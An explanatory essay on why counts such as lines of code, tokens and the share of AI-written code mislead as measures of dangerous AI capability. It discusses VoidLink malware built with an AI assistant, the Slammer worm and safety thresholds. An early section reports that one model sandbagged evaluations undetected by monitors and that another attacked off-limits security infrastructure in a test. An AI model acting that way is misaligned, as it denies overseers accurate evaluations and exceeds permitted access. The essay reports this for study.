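# Why output volume misleads as a proxy for dangerous AI capability

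## Dangerous capability and the counts used to judge it

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers test for these capabilities, and the results affect whether a company releases a system and what safeguards it adds first. Testers can't measure a capability directly, so they use proxies, which are easier to measure and stand in for it.

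Many public proxies for dangerous capability are counts. A company or security firm may report how many lines of code an AI system wrote, how many tokens it used (the units of text a language model reads and writes, each about a short word or part of one), how many test tasks it completed, how many software vulnerabilities it found, or how many requests it sent to a target. These volume measures count what a system produces, consumes or attempts, and give no weight to difficulty, novelty or success. The numbers are often large and often accurate, but whether they are evidence of danger is a separate question.

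### Ability, tendency and harm

"Severe" has a fairly definite meaning in this field. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

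An ability in this sense is only what a system can do. What it tends to do (the usual word is propensity) is a different property, and the two can move in opposite directions. They did so in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. OpenAI also gave both models a simulated test in which the assigned task was extremely hard and an attack on the surrounding security infrastructure offered a way round it. Sol went for the off-limits targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. (Sol ran without the safeguards of the commercial product, so the 56% is not a rate for ordinary use.)

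Astra's clean result should also be read with caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and that when testers push it to evade monitoring, it can deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors catching it. OpenAI saw this mostly when Astra was instructed to do it, but it means that a test of ability or tendency can give too low a result.

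Harm depends on many facts about the world that a model's output does not contain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, advises developers to specify the tools, skills and resources a successful attack requires, and how capable the attackers are, from novices to organised groups that can stay inside a network for months. An exploit does nothing if everyone has patched the flaw, but it may do great damage if hospitals still run the old version, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases. When Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before.

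### Safety evaluations and threat reports

Most public claims about dangerous capability come from two kinds of document. One kind reports the results of safety evaluations, which are tests run on an AI system under controlled conditions to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers commonly publish theirs when they release a model. The cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, an assessment against Google's capability levels, elicitation (the effort to draw out the model's best performance) and testing by independent outsiders. Governments also publish evaluations. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has evaluated leading models since November 2023, and covers models released up to October 2025. It put their average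 success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, against just over 10% in early 2024. That result includes the difficulty of the tasks and the rate of success, which a count of solved tasks would leave out.

A threat report describes misuse that has already happened. It usually comes from an AI developer that has reviewed its own usage records, or a security firm that has investigated break-ins. SC Media noted that OpenAI has published reports on threat groups, some of them state-sponsored, that misused its models, and has banned their accounts. Such reports have the great advantage of covering real attackers. But a developer can see every request an attacker sent to its model and little of what happened to the victim, so activity is the easiest thing for it to count.

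### How the companies word their thresholds

If output volume were a good guide to danger, one might expect AI companies to mention it in their own thresholds for dangerous capability. These thresholds matter beyond the companies because the frameworks that contain them have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

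OpenAI's and Google's frameworks have thresholds for both cyberattack and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none specific to cyberattack. In the table, a "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a "hardened" target has serious defences.

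| Threshold | Domain | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Cyber | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | The model develops working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
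| Google, uplift level 1 | Cyber | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | AI research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | AI research | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
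| OpenAI, Critical | AI research | A superhuman research agent exists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google, acceleration and automation level 1 | AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially over historical rates through use of the model (acceleration), or the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost (automation) |

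No row contains a number of lines, tokens, tasks, vulnerabilities or requests. Most describe an accomplishment, such as breaking into a defended system or replacing a research team. The exception is Google's cyber threshold, which describes a level of harm, so testers still have to work out which accomplishments would cause that much harm.

Some thresholds do involve quantity. OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits in "many" systems, and its High level partly reflects OpenAI's concern that automation will increase the volume of familiar kinds of attack. Both refer to working attacks rather than attempts. The research thresholds are partly about speed. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a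 gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not give twice the progress. A company whose staff produce twice as much code with AI may therefore be far below the threshold.

OpenAI's decision on Astra shows a threshold of this kind in use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported later that month that the company was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change, but on 1 September OpenAI still applied the 2025 text and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI says its staff worried about contamination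 (the model might have met the answers in training), so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this test while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it took over both. These counts are tiny, but they are important evidence of capability because the targets were hard and some of the flaws were new.

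### Three premises between a count and a danger

An argument that starts from a count and ends in a claim of danger has to cross the same ground without that kind of evidence. It needs three premises, which people who make the argument seldom write down:

1. The count tracks the work accomplished.
2. The work accomplished tracks the hardest thing the system can do.
3. That ability tracks the harm the system could cause.

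One quantity "tracks" another if the two rise together and rank systems in the same order. Each premise can fail without the others. An agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools) may send a hundred thousand requests to a login page and never get in, in which case the first premise fails. It may write ten thousand correct short scripts, any of which a student could write. That is real work, but it reveals almost nothing about the upper limit of the system's ability, so the second premise fails. Or it may solve a very hard exploitation puzzle in software that nobody uses, in which case the third fails. The later sections show which premise fails for each of the common counts.

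Errors accumulate along a chain, so the count can be a poor measure of harm even if each premise roughly holds. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, which would be good by the standards of most social science, and the errors in different links are unrelated. The correlation between the count and the harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so the count explains about a quarter of the variation in harm (0.51 squared is 0.26). If the errors are related, the correlation can be even lower. Two links of 0.7 each are compatible with no correlation between the two ends.

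Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, describe the same difficulty in software research, using the example of a tool that finds bugs. Finding more bugs should help developers fix more, which should reduce faults, improve the code and eventually make the project succeed. But each step also has other causes, so a researcher who counts only the bugs found may praise a tool even though the bugs it finds are too hard to fix or do not matter to anyone. Measuring project success directly would take hundreds of teams and several years. Ralph and colleagues recommend an outcome between the two that is meaningful but still practical to measure, whereas a count of AI output, like a count of bugs found, measures only the first step.

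### Construct validity

Psychologists and software researchers use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures the attribute people say it captures. Kaner and Bond (2004) give the fullest treatment for software in *Software Engineering Metrics*, where they begin by asking what a measurement is.

Kaner and Bond describe a teacher who grades students by where they sit. A student at the front and centre gets 100, one in the far rear corner gets 0, and the rest get grades in between, based on their distance from the lectern. This counts as measurement under one well-known definition, which requires only that someone assign numbers to things according to a rule. The rule is clear, and two teachers with a tape measure would agree on every grade, but the grades have no systematic tie to how well the students have done. Kaner and Bond therefore define measurement as the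 empirical, objective assignment of numbers to attributes, in order to describe them, "according to a rule derived from a model or theory". The theory has to explain why a change in the attribute would change the number. In their view, a correlation is a weak substitute for this explanation. If keen students choose the front row, as they may, grades will correlate with performance, but moving a weak student forward would raise her grade without teaching her anything.

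IEEE 1061, an industry standard of the time, treated "direct" metrics, those that depend on no other attribute, as valid from the start and used them to check all the rest. This is roughly the view that some measures, such as a count of lines of code, are too simple to need a theory. One of its examples of a direct metric was mean time to failure as a measure of a program's reliability. Kaner and Bond criticize that phrase almost word by word.

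The mean time between failures may not describe any actual user, since a word processor can hardly ever fail for a professional secretary and fail constantly for an occasional typist. The meaning of "time" is also unclear. Two weeks between failures is appalling for someone who uses the program ten minutes a day but not so bad for someone who runs it around the clock. "Failure" is hard to define too. A 1981 word processor called Gutenberg had a command, DS, that deleted the whole screen, with no undo. Users who had been scrolling sentence by sentence with a similar command typed DS to delete a sentence and lost a screenful of work. The manual documented the command and the designers intended it, so by the specification nothing had failed. Lines of code raise the same kind of question, because someone has to decide what counts as a line and what counts as code. Kaner and Bond conclude that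 all metrics need validation, including the supposedly direct ones.

They offer ten questions for doing it, and several apply directly to AI. They ask what the measure is for, and hold that validation matters more as the stakes rise, so a regulator may need a better-validated number than a programmer keeping private notes. They ask how widely the measure will apply, because one that works within a team can fail across a company. Similarly, a token count that is informative for one model on one set of tasks can mislead when used to compare models. They also ask about scale. A count of 200 is twice a count of 100, but nobody knows what it would mean for one system to be twice as able to break into networks as another, and an expert can often only rank the two. In the ninth question, on construct validity, they ask what model connects the attribute to the number, and why the number should rise,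 and by how much, if the attribute rose by 20%. For most volume measures of AI, the three premises above are the only model available.

*Making Software Metrics Useful* (Tempero and Ralph, 2026) gives an example of a count mistaken for a measure of something else. Somebody notices that gardens with rocks in them are harder to manage and decides to measure garden quality by counting rocks. This would work only if the garden with fewer rocks were always better, and it isn't, because rocks differ in size and some are good for the soil. Dividing by area to get "rock density" does not help. The count is still a good measure of the number of rocks. Similarly, a token count is a good measure of the number of tokens, but it is a mistake to call it a measure of another attribute, such as dangerous capability.

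They propose combining several metrics that each capture a different side of the attribute, rather than looking for the single best one. An imperfect metric can be included if it correlates with the attribute. For AI systems, the obvious measures to add to a count are functional depth (how long, difficult and interdependent a piece of work a system can complete with a working result), novelty (how far the result goes beyond what was already known or available) and reliability (how often the system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task under the same conditions).

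Even a sound measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. People who gain from a higher number find ways to raise it without changing what it stood for. For example, a company that rewards its staff for using tokens should expect token use to rise, and a teacher who announces the seating rule should expect more students to sit in the front row. Kaner and Bond address this problem in their tenth question, about side effects, using two terms from the management scholar Robert Austin. A measurement system produces distortion when it gives employees a reason to spend their time on the number instead of on the organisation's goals. It is dysfunctional when they end up contributing less than they would have with no measurement at all.

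## Lines of code as a measure of software and of malware

Lines of code (LOC) are one of the oldest measures of volume in computing. Companies used them routinely by the late 1960s, and researchers have been looking for a better measure since the mid-1970s. LOC matters again because language models write code very quickly, and a large program naturally seems like a sign of great ability.

### What counts as a line

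A line count depends on rules that reports rarely state. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino, 2026), a study of 658 leaked malware projects, distinguishes physical, logical, comment and blank lines. A physical line is a line of text in the file. A logical line is one complete instruction, however much text it takes up. Comments are notes for human readers, which the computer ignores. Definitions of "physical line" also vary. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of source code from 6,032 pieces of Windows malware, excludes comments and blanks from its count of physical lines, while a text editor numbers every line.

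One programmer might write the instruction "if the password is wrong, add one to the number of failed attempts and stop" on a single line. Another might put the condition, the two actions and the two enclosing brackets on separate lines, with a comment above and a blank line below. The first version has one line and the second has five, or seven if the tool counts comments and blank lines, although both behave identically.

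A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, ignores most of this layout. It works on the names, numbers and symbols of the programming language, which are called tokens (similar to a language model's tokens, but not the same). Hopkins and Hatton (2019), in *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, counted tokens and executable lines in a large library of mathematical routines and found that the two rose together closely, though not perfectly. But that library was in a single language, and line counts are much harder to compare between languages. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, note that a line of assembly language, which spells out nearly every step the processor takes, is not comparable to a line in a higher-level language. Sorting a list of names takes one line of Python and may take dozens in assembly.

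Borrowed code also distorts line counts. If a programmer calls a ready-made encryption package, the count includes the call but not the thousands of lines inside the package. If the programmer copies the package into the project folder, the count may include them all. Counts can also include whole files that programming tools generated automatically. Malware developers also obfuscate their code, making it deliberately hard to read, and sometimes do so by adding useless instructions, which raises the line count.

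The choice of programs can matter even more than the choice of rule. *Cyber Defense Strategy*, slides from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives an average of 125 lines for over 9,000 malware samples. Li and colleagues' average is 5,721 lines, about 46 times as many. An older collection, *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), averages 6,567 lines for malware from 1975 to 2016, so growth over time can't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that DARPA's samples included bare exploits and small attack tools, while the other two collections hold mostly whole projects.

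In its slides, DARPA compared those 125 lines with security software that was approaching 10 million. Communications of the ACM reported the same comparison from Peiter Zatko, who introduced a DARPA programme for small security projects. The worry then was that attackers needed so little code. In claims about AI, the alarm is usually about a large number of lines, so people have used both low and high line counts as evidence of danger.

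### One count for three attributes

Fenton and Neil describe how line count came to be used as a proxy for at least three attributes of a program at once: effort, functionality (how much the program does), and complexity. Managers judged programmers' productivity by lines of code per month, and early cost-prediction models took program length as their main input, so both treated line count as a measure of effort. In 1971, Akiyama used thousands of lines of code (KLOC) to predict fault density in the parts of a program, treating length as a measure of complexity.

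A program can have one of these attributes without the others. A table of every postcode in a country is long but simple, and a tool can produce it in seconds, while a short routine for scheduling trains might take a specialist months. Researchers knew this well by the mid-1970s, and the growing variety of programming languages made the problem urgent. Yet when Fenton and Neil looked at industrial practice a quarter of a century later, companies were still counting lines. Fenton and Neil explain that the count is easy to collect, that people can picture a 100-line program, and that the more sophisticated alternatives were not obviously more valid.

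One alternative was the function point, which Allan Albrecht introduced in 1979 to measure what a program does for its user. *Key Software Metrics*, an online overview from the same period as Fenton and Neil's paper, gives the procedure. An analyst counts the program's inputs, outputs, queries, data files and the files it shares with other programs. Each element gets a weight according to its type and difficulty, and the weighted sum is the unadjusted function count (UFC). The analyst then rates 14 features of the system to get a technical complexity factor (TCF) between 0.65 and 1.35, and multiplies the two:

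function points = UFC × TCF

Suppose a small login program has three inputs, two outputs and one data file, all of average difficulty. The usual weights are 4 for an input, 5 for an output and 10 for a file, so the unadjusted function point count is 12 + 10 + 10, or 32. Depending on the ratings, the program has between 21 and 43 function points.

A function point count does not depend on the programming language, and an analyst can work it out from a specification before anyone writes code. But counting takes considerable personal judgement, the adjustment factor adds little in practice, and *Key Software Metrics* mentions doubts about whether function points measure functionality at all. The method is especially awkward for malware. The analyst scores what a user can see, and much malware is valuable to its owner because the user of the infected machine sees nothing.

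*The MalSource Dataset* calculates function points from line counts, using a conversion rate for each language, a shortcut that practitioners call backfiring. The result therefore depends only on the number of lines and the language. Li and colleagues report averages of 66 function points for MalSource and 57 for their own collection, almost exactly 100 lines per function point in both cases. They argue that the functionality of malware is not shrinking even though recent samples are shorter, because ready-made packages and cloud services now do part of the work. This is plausible, but their function points can't support it, because those fell along with the line counts.

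Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, from 1976, measures a program's structure and in theory does not depend on its length. It counts the independent paths through the program, which usually equals the number of decisions plus one. The password instruction above contains one decision, so its complexity is 2 whether it is written in one line or seven. A program of 500 lines with no decisions has a complexity of 1.

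### Complexity metrics mostly repeat size

In real programs it has a great deal to do with length. The library that Hopkins and Hatton studied had been in use for about 30 years and held 266,123 executable lines in 3,659 components. They fitted a straight line to the two measures and got

executable lines = 3.96 × cyclomatic complexity

with an adjusted R² of 0.925, which means that the line accounts for more than nine tenths of the variation. The library's programmers put in a decision about every four lines, so anyone who counted decisions was very nearly counting lines. Hopkins and Hatton call the two measures "almost interchangeable", like slightly noisy readings of the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. (They forced their line to pass through zero, and R² tends to come out higher with that method than with an ordinary fit, so 0.925 probably flatters the match a little.)

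That was old Fortran code, and modern software might behave differently. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on programs built around a language model. They studied 118 components from 18 open-source projects. To gauge how much trouble each component had caused, they used the project's history to count the parts that had needed repeated fixes, the months in which someone had changed the component, and the people who had worked on it.

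Longer components cause more trouble, so any metric that grows with length will seem to predict trouble, a problem called the size confound. Xu and colleagues corrected for it with partial correlations, which in effect compare components of the same length. The correction reduced cyclomatic complexity's correlation with trouble from 0.39 to 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 52 metrics they tried, 42 failed the test.

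Earlier research supports this. Xu and colleagues cite El Emam's finding that most of a well-known set of code metrics are no longer associated with faults after controlling for size. They also cite a survey of 72 studies on predicting defects, in which simply ranking the parts of a program by length matched or beat most of the sophisticated methods. Still, length is not a great predictor, and it explained only a fifth of the variation in defects in Hopkins and Hatton's library.

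Most of the ten metrics that survived count distinct things, such as how many separate places in the code call the language model, or how many separate stores of memory the component manages. One component may have 3 such stores and another of the same length may have 30. The surviving correlations are modest, between 0.22 and 0.40, and they concern maintenance burden rather than danger. Because of the size confound, a report that a model's programs have become both longer and "more complex" may describe only one change.

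### From lines to person-months

Effort is the attribute for which people have made the most exact use of line counts. The best-known formula comes from COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. In its basic form, for the simplest type of project, it is

effort in person-months = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05

where a person-month is one person's work for a month. The exponent is slightly above 1, so effort grows a little faster than size. Doubling the length of a program multiplies the effort by 2^1.05, or about 2.07.

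For a program of 88,000 lines, KLOC is 88. Raising 88 to the power 1.05 gives about 110, and multiplying by 2.4 gives about 264 person-months, or 22 years of one person's work. A companion formula, 2.5 × effort^0.38, gives a schedule of just under 21 months, which implies a team of about 13 people.

*Key Software Metrics* presents the basic model as accurate only to an order of magnitude, so 264 person-months is a rough estimate. The constants used here are for what Boehm called organic projects, stand-alone systems that a company builds for its own use. With his constants for software under tight technical constraints (3.6 and 1.20), the same 88,000 lines come to about 780 person-months.

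The overview's main objection is that managers need the estimate before the program exists, when they have to guess its length. In one experiment, managers read complete specifications for 16 projects, and their guesses were off by 64% on average. Researchers can count the lines in leaked malware, so they can apply COCOMO to it without guessing. *The MalSource Dataset* reports that the size of malware and its estimated development effort both grew nearly tenfold per decade. But COCOMO calculates effort from the line count, so the two figures reflect the same trend.

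The constants also depend on the assumption that programmers are human, which nobody in 1981 had reason to state. Models of this kind come from fitting a curve to records of past projects, and people wrote the code in all of those.

### VoidLink

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) documents a program for which that assumption was false. VoidLink is a Linux malware framework, a set of components that an attacker can combine to suit different targets. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, thought an advanced group had built it until they found internal project files on a server that the developer had left open. The files suggest that one person, working with an AI coding assistant, started the project in late November 2025. According to a test document dated 4 December, about a week later, the program already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

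VoidLink is comparable in length to some of the largest malware in the MalSource collection. The effort column shows the basic COCOMO estimate for each line count.

| Program | Lines of code | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Card-stealing trojans in *The MalSource Dataset* | about 3,000 | about 8 person-months |
| Zeus, a banking trojan | 61,752 | about 182 person-months |
| VoidLink, after about a week | over 88,000 | about 264 person-months |
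| KINS, a banking trojan | 89,460 | about 269 person-months |

One person working for one week is about a quarter of a person-month, so the estimate of 264 person-months for VoidLink is too high by a factor of roughly 1,000. COCOMO's fuller versions can correct for factors such as the team's experience. *Key Software Metrics* gives example multipliers of 0.7 for a highly experienced team and 1.3 for an inexperienced one. Corrections of that size are far too small to account for the error.

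The figure of 88,000 lines may well be inflated. Check Point does not say how the lines were counted. The developer gave the AI a small existing codebase to start from, although the AI seems to have rewritten it entirely. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* analyzes a separate leak that Elastic attributes to the same developer. It covers the rootkit, the part of VoidLink that hides the rest from a computer's owner, and describes at least four generations of it and ten successive versions of one component. A simple line-counting tool would count all ten if they were in the same folder, though only the last may be in use. It is unknown how many of these versions the 88,000 lines include, and some may have been written after the count.

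Elastic also found tutorial-style comments, typical of code from language models, that explained even trivial three-line loops. The leak contained three copies of a header file that tools generate from the Linux kernel, and one copy of such a file often exceeds 100,000 lines. The count of 88,000 lines therefore probably excludes these headers, but a careless count of the same folder could have been several times higher for the same program.

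The formula would overestimate the work even if nine tenths of the lines were discarded as duplicates, comments and filler. The remaining 8,800 lines would still come to about 24 person-months, or two years of work for one person, but the developer took a week. An investigator who finds a very large piece of malware can no longer infer that a large team wrote it.

The project's documents were just as misleading. The earliest plan set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, and the developer's files later described the code as a 30-week engineering effort, which suggested a well-funded, well-staffed organisation. Check Point concluded that an AI model had written the plan and then probably used it as instructions for building the program. There is no sign that the three teams existed. The 30-week figure is a model's projection of how long such a project would take, so it is not an independent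 check on the 264 person-months.

The evidence that VoidLink is sophisticated is independent of its line count. Check Point had already reached that judgement from a working program, whose modules functioned, fitted together and could adapt to different environments. Elastic, working from the source code, also judged the technical sophistication to be genuine and said its analysts had rarely seen the rootkit's design in real attacks.

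The file sizes that Elastic reports suggest that the total line count has little to do with the hardest parts of the project. Three stand-alone versions of the rootkit, for different generations of Linux, are 1,148, 767 and 876 lines long. Software that alters the core of an operating system without crashing it is among the harder kinds to write, yet each of these files is about 1% of the whole project. The 876-line version is the most recent. It added new protections but is about a quarter shorter than the oldest version, which has the most extensive comments.

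VoidLink is harder to interpret as evidence of what the AI system could do by itself, because the developer also contributed to the result. Check Point stresses that the developer was capable, and Elastic found signs that a person tested the code on real machines and sent problems back to the model. Check Point tried to reproduce the process by giving the recovered plans to a model in the same programming tool, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This makes it unlikely that the original result was luck, and it suggests that much of the program's quality came from the detailed specifications and tests, which a count of lines of code leaves out.

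The first of the three premises set out earlier fails for VoidLink if "work accomplished" means human labour. If it means function, the premise happens to hold, but only evidence other than the line count can establish that, because a useless program could also have 88,000 lines.

### A worm of 376 bytes

Conversely, a tiny program can do a lot of damage. Slammer was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone's help. It was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph of text. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines after its release on 25 January 2003, and that it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals.

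A machine instruction takes up at least one byte, so Slammer cannot contain more than 376 of them. Even if its author wrote each one on a separate line, the basic COCOMO estimate would be less than one person-month of effort. The estimate for VoidLink is at least 300 times as large. There is no public record of VoidLink causing anything like Slammer's disruption.

Slammer spread quickly partly because it was small. The whole worm fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet, and an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was about ten times as long and took 37 minutes to double. But Code Red eventually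 infected more than 359,000 machines, several times Slammer's known total, so size is not a useful way to rank the two.

Slammer also did not require exceptional ability. A security researcher, David Litchfield, had found the flaw it used, and Microsoft had released a fix about six months before the outbreak. The worm's author made two mistakes in the code that picked new targets at random, so any single copy would keep missing large parts of the internet. The worm did so much damage because many thousands of machines still lacked the fix. The third premise, which connects ability to harm, therefore fails in this case.

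Volume did play a part in the damage, but it was a volume of traffic. Slammer had no destructive payload. About three minutes after its release, infected machines were together sending more than 55 million probes a second, which overloaded networks and crashed equipment. Someone who wanted to predict the harm would have learned much more from the rate of spread and the number of unpatched machines than from any property of the source code. (Even so, the harm fell well short of what OpenAI's framework calls severe.)

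### When a line count is informative

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on AI coding tools, argues in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code* (2026) that measuring productivity by lines of code can make sense, contrary to the common view. Before AI agents, he says, 200 lines of working, debugged code was an extremely good day for a software engineer, and 50 or 60 was normal. If an engineer with agents can now produce a thousand such lines in a day, he argues, something important has changed.

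The figures are rough but consistent with the rest of the evidence. For a program of VoidLink's size, COCOMO's estimate is about 333 lines per person-month, or about 17 per working day. That is lower than Willison's normal daily output, partly because the formula covers design and testing as well as writing code. VoidLink grew by more than 12,000 lines a day, which is too much for one unaided person under any reasonable counting rule. The line count is therefore good evidence that someone or something other than the developer was writing the code.

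Willison attaches the condition that the code must be of the same quality as before (tested, maintainable and so on). He adds that reaching this standard with agents takes a great deal of skill and experience. His argument depends mostly on this condition, because length becomes a fair guide to how much work is in two bodies of code once someone has established that they are equally good, are in the same language and do comparable jobs. Most public claims about AI and lines of code give the length but omit the condition. Fenton and Neil similarly wrote in 1999 that the major problem with simple metrics was their use in isolation. They wanted to combine size and fault counts with other evidence, such as how thoroughly a team had tested its product.

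When the condition is met, the line count may even be some evidence of ability. The parts of a working program have to fit together, and keeping 88,000 lines consistent is harder than writing 88 unrelated scripts of a thousand lines each. But Willison's claim is about productivity, and a thousand lines of routine, well-tested code would fully meet his standard.

Willison also gives two reasons why more code may be worth less than it seems. First, people still have to understand the code they own. He says he can produce code a hundred times faster than before but can't keep track of a hundred times as much of it. Second, software can lose what Fred Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month*, called conceptual integrity, which means that a well-designed program covers the right things and contains no surprises. When a new feature took a week, programmers dropped many of their odder ideas. Now that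 it may take minutes, they add the feature, which raises the line count and makes the software grow in strange directions. Claire Giordano, his interviewer, compared the result to the Winchester Mystery House, a Californian mansion whose owner kept adding rooms for decades.

These drawbacks may trouble an attacker less than a company, because a company has to maintain its software for years, while malware may only need to work until defenders notice it. Vouvoutsis and colleagues compared their leaked malware with 249 ordinary open-source projects and found that the malware was generally smaller, had less documentation and made less use of the structures that keep large programs manageable. They took this as a sign that its developers cared more about speed and secrecy than about upkeep. Malware could therefore probably fail the "maintainable" part of Willison's condition and still be almost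 as dangerous. It would still have to meet the "tested" part, and showing that it does requires a working program rather than a line count.

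## The share of code written by AI as a sign of automated AI research

AI companies regularly publish the percentage of their code that AI writes. The number matters for safety because writing software is a large part of AI research, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have thresholds for AI that automates this research. They worry about a feedback loop in which each better model speeds up work on the next. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues against recursive self-improvement without human oversight while alignment remains so uncertain.

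The percentage is one line count divided by another, so it has all the faults of line counts. It also depends on the choice of denominator.

### One company, several percentages

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

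*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws on Amodei's statements and conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimates that AI was then writing about 50% of the lines the company merged, meaning those that went into code other employees might use. On a minority of teams, the share was about 90%. The company-wide share was also closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all useful code, such as scripts run once and thrown away.

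Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code in a week, 500 of them written by AI, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of useful throwaway scripts. AI's share of the merged code is 50%, but its share of all useful code is 4,500 out of 5,000 lines, or 90%. Redwood Research thinks most people who hear such a figure have merged code in mind.

The same ambiguity affected coverage of Anthropic's June 2026 figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the share of merged lines in its headline, while The Decoder used "over 90%" for the same report. Anthropic gives both figures and explains in a footnote that the higher one includes scripts and experimental code. It considers the lower one conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines are in files that no human wrote either.

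Other figures have different denominators again. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports Google's own number and a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. The 100% claims that Fortune (2026) collected come from individuals: Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher.

| Whose code | Date | AI's share | What the share covers |
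|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | before February 2025 | low single digits | merged lines |
| Anthropic (Redwood Research's estimate) | October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines |
| Anthropic | mid-2026 | 90% or more | also scripts and experimental code |
| Google | autumn 2025 | 50% | new code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code, which engineers approve |
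| Cherny and Roon | January 2026 | 100% | one person's own code |
| 1,149 professionals in Sonar's survey | 2025 | 42% on average | code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" |

Comparisons within a company are fairly safe if its method stayed the same. The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code clearly rose a great deal in 15 months. But nobody can tell from these numbers whether Anthropic was ahead of Google in the spring of 2026, because "new code" may not mean merged lines.

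### Why 100% would not settle the speed of research

Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, of which a share s goes on coding. If AI makes coding a times as fast, the coding now takes s/a, and everything else still takes 1 − s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If researchers spend 40% of their time coding, then s = 0.4, and a fourfold coding speed-up gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43. An unlimited coding speed-up gives 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. A ten-week project would therefore take seven weeks with the fourfold speed-up, and at least six however fast coding becomes, because meetings, thinking and waiting for experiments still take as long as before.

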